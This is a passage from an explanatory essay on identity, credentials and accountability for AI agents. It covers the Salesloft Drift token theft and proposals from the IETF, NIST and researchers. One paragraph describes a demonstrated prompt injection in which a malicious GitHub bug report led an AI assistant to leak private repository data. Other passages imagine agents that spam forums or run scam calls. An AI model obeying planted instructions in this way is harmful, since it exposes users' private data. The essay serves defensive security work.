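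Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which contains the company's security notices, says that the attackers first got into its account on GitHub. They later entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon and obtained the tokens there. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of the thefts that followed. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed timeline as one of the victims. Together, they give this sequence:

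| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attackers have access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 August to at least 18 August | They use Drift's tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 12 August | They enter Cloudflare's Salesforce system |
| 17 August | They copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
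| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables the Drift account and revokes its client secrets |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attackers also stole tokens for Drift Email, and has revoked them |

The tokens were genuine. Customers had approved Drift's access, and Salesforce accepted the tokens as it should have. Larsen and colleagues say the theft didn't involve a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. The attackers used the chatbot's tokens without going through the chatbot, so its behaviour wasn't at fault either.

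Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Record names two security companies besides Cloudflare that confirmed thefts, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text of its support cases and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

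Revocation in the authorisation layer closed the attackers' route into Salesforce, but for Cloudflare it came three days after the main theft. Cloudflare then heard nothing for another three days. Salesloft's 20 August notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), didn't mention the token theft. It also told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. Eight days later, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

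The response also differed by type of credential. Salesloft could invalidate the affected OAuth tokens for all its customers by replacing the client keys that it managed centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves at that service. They also had to invalidate any passwords or access keys in the stolen data, because only the owner or issuer could do so.

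Shorter access tokens might not have helped much, because the attackers had stolen refresh tokens too. Checking where requests came from looks more promising. Salesloft told its integration partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of IP addresses, and that they should treat any other successful connection as suspect. If customers had enforced such a list in August, the attackers could not have used the tokens from their own servers. They might still have sent requests through Drift's cloud environment, but that would have taken more work and carried a greater risk of discovery.

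The attackers deleted the export job from Cloudflare's Salesforce system, but Cloudflare later reconstructed the theft from the remaining log entries.

### Layers that fail together

One break-in at Drift gave the attackers access to hundreds of companies, regardless of how each company protected its own staff's logins. A single stolen credential can give attackers similarly broad access inside one company if it defeats several layers.

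Suppose the invoice agent has three layers of protection and each stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Now suppose an attacker has stolen a credential that defeats two of the layers. Only the third can still stop the attack:

1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 1 in 10

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for the invoice agent or for a real system like it. In this example, even a rare shared weakness matters. If only one attacker in a hundred had the stolen credential, about 2 attacks in 1,000 would succeed, and half of those would come from that one per cent.

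The first calculation also assumes that every layer has a chance to stop every attack, which is often untrue. Chu offers a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack that stays entirely within another. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that cross layers, as real ones often do, but the €4,200 fraud fits it well. The sandbox would have stopped none of those payments, so counting it as a 90% barrier would make the company look ten times safer than it was.

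The company can look for shared weaknesses by listing what a thief could do with each credential. A thief who stole the invoice agent's access token would still be subject to the payment limits and the account check. A thief who stole an administrator's password might get past nearly every control, if that administrator can edit the directory, the sandbox's network rules, the supplier records and the stored logs.

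The company could reduce that risk by putting the supplier records and the log storage under separate accounts that this administrator can't use. A thief with the administrator's password could still register a false agent and open a network route for it, but couldn't delete the log entries or add a new bank account for the agent to pay.

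## Do agents need an identity layer of their own?

Most of the invoice agent's protection comes from technology that companies already use for other software, such as SPIFFE credentials, OAuth tokens and audit logs. Engineers and researchers disagree about what agents need beyond that, partly because they have different receivers in mind. The company's own payment service can look up the agent in the company directory, but a web forum or a telephone company can't.

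### Agents as ordinary workloads

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent like any other running program. Their draft explains how to combine or extend existing standards and identifies gaps for later standards to fill, but it defines no new protocols.

This position is strong inside a single company. The payment service can check a signature without information on whether the program behind it uses a language model, and the company's staff already know how to run these systems. Developers would also probably make at least as many mistakes with a new protocol as with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in every OAuth server they tested, more than a decade after OAuth 2.0 became a standard.

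By 9 September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption gives the group control of the text but does not mean the IETF has approved it. The last version before adoption was marked "informational", the IETF's category for documents that offer guidance without setting a standard.

### Agents as principals with an owner

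Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop, argues that an agent should be a principal, meaning that the identity system recognises it in its own right, as it does an employee. The paper finds a gap in each category that companies use now. An agent that borrows Ana's session appears as Ana in every log. A service account often has no owner or expiry date. A workload identity shows which program is running but not for whom. A browser plugin may not appear in the identity system at all.

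Kalyanasundaram's proposal differs little technically from that of Kasselman and colleagues. Kalyanasundaram accepts workload identity as a foundation, cites their draft, and wants to extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, not replace them. The main addition is an administrative requirement that every agent have a unique identity and a "liable owner", a person or team that answers for it. Regular checks confirm that the agent still needs its access and has an owner.

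Companies could store this information with SCIM, a standard for creating, changing and deleting accounts across many systems. An administrator could add fields for an agent's owner and model version, then search by them. If the manager who owns the invoice agent resigned, the administrator could list all her agents and find new owners for them. Retiring the invoice agent would also remove the PDF sub-agent's identity and any permission it had received. Listing an owner in the directory gives the company someone to ask about a bad payment, but doesn't determine who is legally liable for it.

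The need for better administration is plausible. Kalyanasundaram cites an industry estimate that service accounts, API keys and other non-human identities outnumber human ones in companies by about 144 to 1.

The paper's security example is less convincing. In May 2025, researchers showed that a malicious bug report on GitHub could make an AI assistant leak data from a user's private repositories. Kalyanasundaram blames the lack of an identity and permission boundary around the assistant, but the leak depended on the assistant's permissions, not its identity. An assistant with its own name, a named owner and access to every repository would have leaked the same data. Recording its identity in the log would only have made it easier to find out which assistant did it.

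Many companies think agents need identities of their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent security in early 2026. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation were among those that wanted agents to have unique credentials, limited permissions and very fast revocation. Some of these organisations sell identity products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may look. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that existing security principles still apply but need some adaptation.

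### Safety information for strangers

An owner's name in the company's directory doesn't help a forum that has never dealt with the company. Chan and colleagues therefore want each instance to carry an ID that shows outsiders its deployer (their term for an organisation that runs AI systems for users), its certifications and any past incidents.

Agent IDs can be compared with the certificates behind HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol. HTTPS spread without a central authority forcing websites to use it, because browsers and search engines favoured it and people learned about its benefits. Agent IDs could spread similarly if online services gave agents with IDs a more reliable interface, or if large companies avoided dealing with agents without them. Governments could also require banks to ask for IDs.

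The comparison has a weakness that Chan and colleagues partly acknowledge. A browser can reject an invalid certificate automatically because the check has a yes-or-no answer, but it is unclear what information about an agent would justify rejecting it. For example, a supplier could verify that the invoice agent made one double payment in March and still not know whether to deal with the agent.

### Credentials without a shared provider

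When the invoice agent contacts a supplier's billing agent, the two companies may have no identity provider in common. They could agree in advance to trust each other's provider, but 100 companies that all wanted to deal with one another would need 4,950 such agreements (100 × 99 ÷ 2). The provider may also have to be online for every login, and it can see who is dealing with whom.

Kalyanasundaram argues that agents working across companies should use decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials instead. A decentralised identifier is one that anybody can use to look up a public key without a prior arrangement. For the invoice agent, the process could work like this:

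1. The company signs a credential that states the agent's identifier, its owner, what it may do and when the credential expires.
2. The agent keeps the credential in a digital wallet and presents it to the billing agent, disclosing only the entries that the supplier needs.
3. The supplier's software looks up the company's public key and checks the signature.
4. It also checks that the company is on a shared list of issuers that the supplier accepts.

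The company doesn't take part in steps 2 to 4, so it can't observe where the agent presents its credential.

Two comments to NIST make similar proposals. Astral's *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* (2026) supports OAuth and SPIFFE for companies but recommends decentralised identifiers for agents on open networks. Its working example is the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. SpruceID, which builds digital wallets and credentials, asks NIST in the summary of its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) to test OAuth delegation against permissions that the agent carries in its own credentials, comparing their security, running costs and ability to handle large numbers of agents. This test would be useful because the case for portable credentials rests mainly on their design.

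The World Wide Web Consortium approved version 2.0 of its standard for verifiable credentials in May 2025, and the EU requires its member states to offer citizens a wallet for such credentials. But these wallets are for people, while an agent may need a credential for only ten minutes, and attackers can hijack the agent in that time. Kalyanasundaram lists revoking credentials quickly as an open problem because the receiver checks a credential without contacting the issuer. It is also unsettled who keeps an agent's keys and who decides which issuers go on the shared list. If the list is widely used, whoever runs it would have much of the power that decentralisation was meant to remove.

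A company can combine all four approaches. The invoice agent could have a SPIFFE credential for the payment service, an owner listed in the directory, a portable credential for suppliers and an incident history for anyone who needs it. It is harder to decide whether an ID that strangers can read is worth the trouble, since they already have other ways to deal with a bad agent.

### A malfunctioning agent and a scam caller

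Chan and colleagues test their proposal on three imagined cases. In one, an agent is certified just before somebody deals with it. In another, an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions without its user's knowledge and starts to spam forums. In the third, a scammer's agent starts several sub-agents at different deployers, and the sub-agents call victims through a telephone company.

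The forums and the telephone company could respond without agent IDs, but each response has a gap:

| Response | Malfunctioning agent | Scam calls | What an ID adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the API key | Stops the agent at one service | Stops one caller until the scammer opens another account | Several services can report the same agent |
| Block the IP address | Stops requests from that address, perhaps including other people's | Stops callers at one address, while others continue | A service can single out one agent at a shared address |
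| Ask the account holder | Works if the user reads the message and acts on it | Warns the scammer | The deployer is a second contact, and can stop the agent |
| Have police trace the IP address | Hardly worth the effort | May work, but takes time and perhaps a warrant | Police can start with the deployer's name and the links between agents |

For the malfunctioning agent, the ID is useful mainly because it links separate complaints. Suppose the agent posts three pieces of spam on each of 40 forums. This is only a small nuisance to each forum, but if every forum reported the posts automatically, the deployer would receive 120 complaints about one ID. It could then investigate the agent, stop it and tell the user. An attentive user with a good interface could do the same, so Chan and colleagues present the ID as a backup for users who are careless or run many agents at once. They also concede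 that it is unclear how much disruption such agents would cause.

The scam case needs more cooperation. The telephone company stores each caller's ID in its call records. After victims complain, police take the IDs to the deployers, who follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. This works only if every deployer recorded which agent had started the one it was running. According to Chan and colleagues, the ID might save investigators time here without letting them do anything they couldn't do before.

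A scammer could also choose a deployer that issues no IDs, or run the agents at home. The telephone company could refuse agents without an ID, but it would first have to recognise that the caller is an agent. IDs therefore look more useful for dealing with accidents involving honest users than for catching criminals who plan ahead.

### Objections to agent IDs

Websites can use an ID that stays the same everywhere to track its user, much as they use cookies. By comparing records, they could learn what Ana's personal assistant reads, buys and asks about. Chan and colleagues worry that advertisers or political campaigns could use this information to influence the assistant, and that services might rank people by their agents' records and unfairly turn some people away. Even an ID without personal data could reveal its user through timestamps and incident reports.

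A new ID for every session would prevent much of the tracking, but it would also discard the history that makes the ID informative. As a compromise, the deployer could give each website a different ID for the same agent and keep a private list that connects them. The deployer could still combine complaints from 40 forums, but the forums couldn't combine their own records or warn each other about the agent. The list would need strong protection. Chan and colleagues point out that an attacker could steal such a database, or a government could force the deployer to reveal its users.

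IDs could also exclude people who run their own agents, because they have no deployer to issue them an ID. If most services required one, these people would have to use a commercial deployer or go without those services. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. People who run their own agents could then get an ID, but services might still prefer agents from large deployers, because an automated ID would be little evidence that an agent is safe. Let's Encrypt similarly checks that an applicant controls a web address, not that the website is honest. Chan and colleagues think agents with IDs could end up dealing mostly with each other, which would leave users little choice but to accept the system and its risks.

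A thief who used the invoice agent's ID could get the company blamed for spam. Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on the ID alone, and want everyone who can access a compromised ID to learn that it is compromised. Logs that the agent can't edit could also help the company by showing that its own agent was idle when the spam went out. People who run agents on laptops, whom IDs might already exclude, might have no such logs and so face a greater risk of false accusation.

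An ID's owner can lend it or use it on someone else's behalf. For example, an agent with a clean record could buy concert tickets for an agent that the ticket seller has blocked. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor and consider it difficult to track or prevent. The risk to the ID's reputation deters only owners who plan to keep using the ID, so it has little effect when anyone can replace an ID for free in a minute.

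The most difficult objection is that a dishonest operator can present no ID. A service could limit what agents without IDs can do, but an agent can pretend to be a person. As an interim measure, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring an agent ID from anyone who fails a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from programs. They expect AI systems to get better at passing these tests and hope that stronger proofs of personhood will replace CAPTCHAs. In that case, enforcing agent IDs would place part of the burden on people, who would be asked to prove that they are human.

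### Requiring IDs only for consequential services

Because of these costs, Chan and colleagues don't want every service to demand an ID. They would concentrate on services through which an agent can directly affect the world, and they give two examples:

- Large financial transactions, such as purchases, share trading and transfers.
- Contact with people through telephone services, online messaging or platforms that hire people for small tasks.

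Under this proposal, the invoice agent would need an ID to transfer €6,200 but not to read a supplier's price list. As with spending limits, the bank would have to apply the threshold to totals, not single payments.

For now, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments. Slowing down agents without IDs seems sensible for a shop or a forum, where a slow agent does little harm. It works less well for phone calls, since a single scam call can cost the victim a lot. A bank would probably want to refuse large transfers from unidentified agents.

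### NIST's project

NIST is trying to turn these ideas into practical guidance. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The paper asked the public which metadata is essential to an agent's identity, whether that metadata should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

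Some of the invoice agent's metadata should be fixed, and some should depend on the task. Its owner and model version should stay in the record until somebody changes them, because the payment service and any later investigator need them whatever the task. Ana's delegation should be in a token that expires with the task. If the company put it in the permanent record, another task might use it by mistake.

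Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to agents inside companies and left out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a reasonable place to start, because a company has more control over its own agents. But it postpones work on the case where Chan's IDs and decentralised identifiers would matter most, when an unknown agent contacts a stranger.

The comment period ended on 2 April, and NIST received more than 600 responses. In August, NIST published *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on these responses and calls for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates them. It recommends building on existing standards, which is close to Kalyanasundaram's position. According to the post, consumers' agents are harder to deal with, because a business has little control over their identity and may not be able to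 tell an agent from a person who shared a password with it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkeys, is working on credentials that link an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for minimal, temporary access and a log that the agent can't alter. The principles cover both consumers' and companies' agents, and NIST plans demonstrations in both settings. It acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully satisfy every principle.

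The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now accepts feedback without a deadline. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a NIST talk on 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as planned. The final product will be a practice guide with example systems and instructions for building them.

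### Too early to judge

The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that independent experts prepare for governments, found it too early to judge how effective such measures are. No later evaluation seems to have changed that. The cases from Chan and colleagues are thought experiments, and the IETF draft and NIST's principles describe how to build identity systems but don't measure how much harm those systems prevent.

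NIST's demonstrations could show whether products from different companies work together and what they cost to run. To find out whether IDs help strangers, researchers would need a different kind of trial. They could release faulty but harmless agents on a group of cooperating websites, give IDs to half of the agents, and measure how long it takes someone to stop each one.
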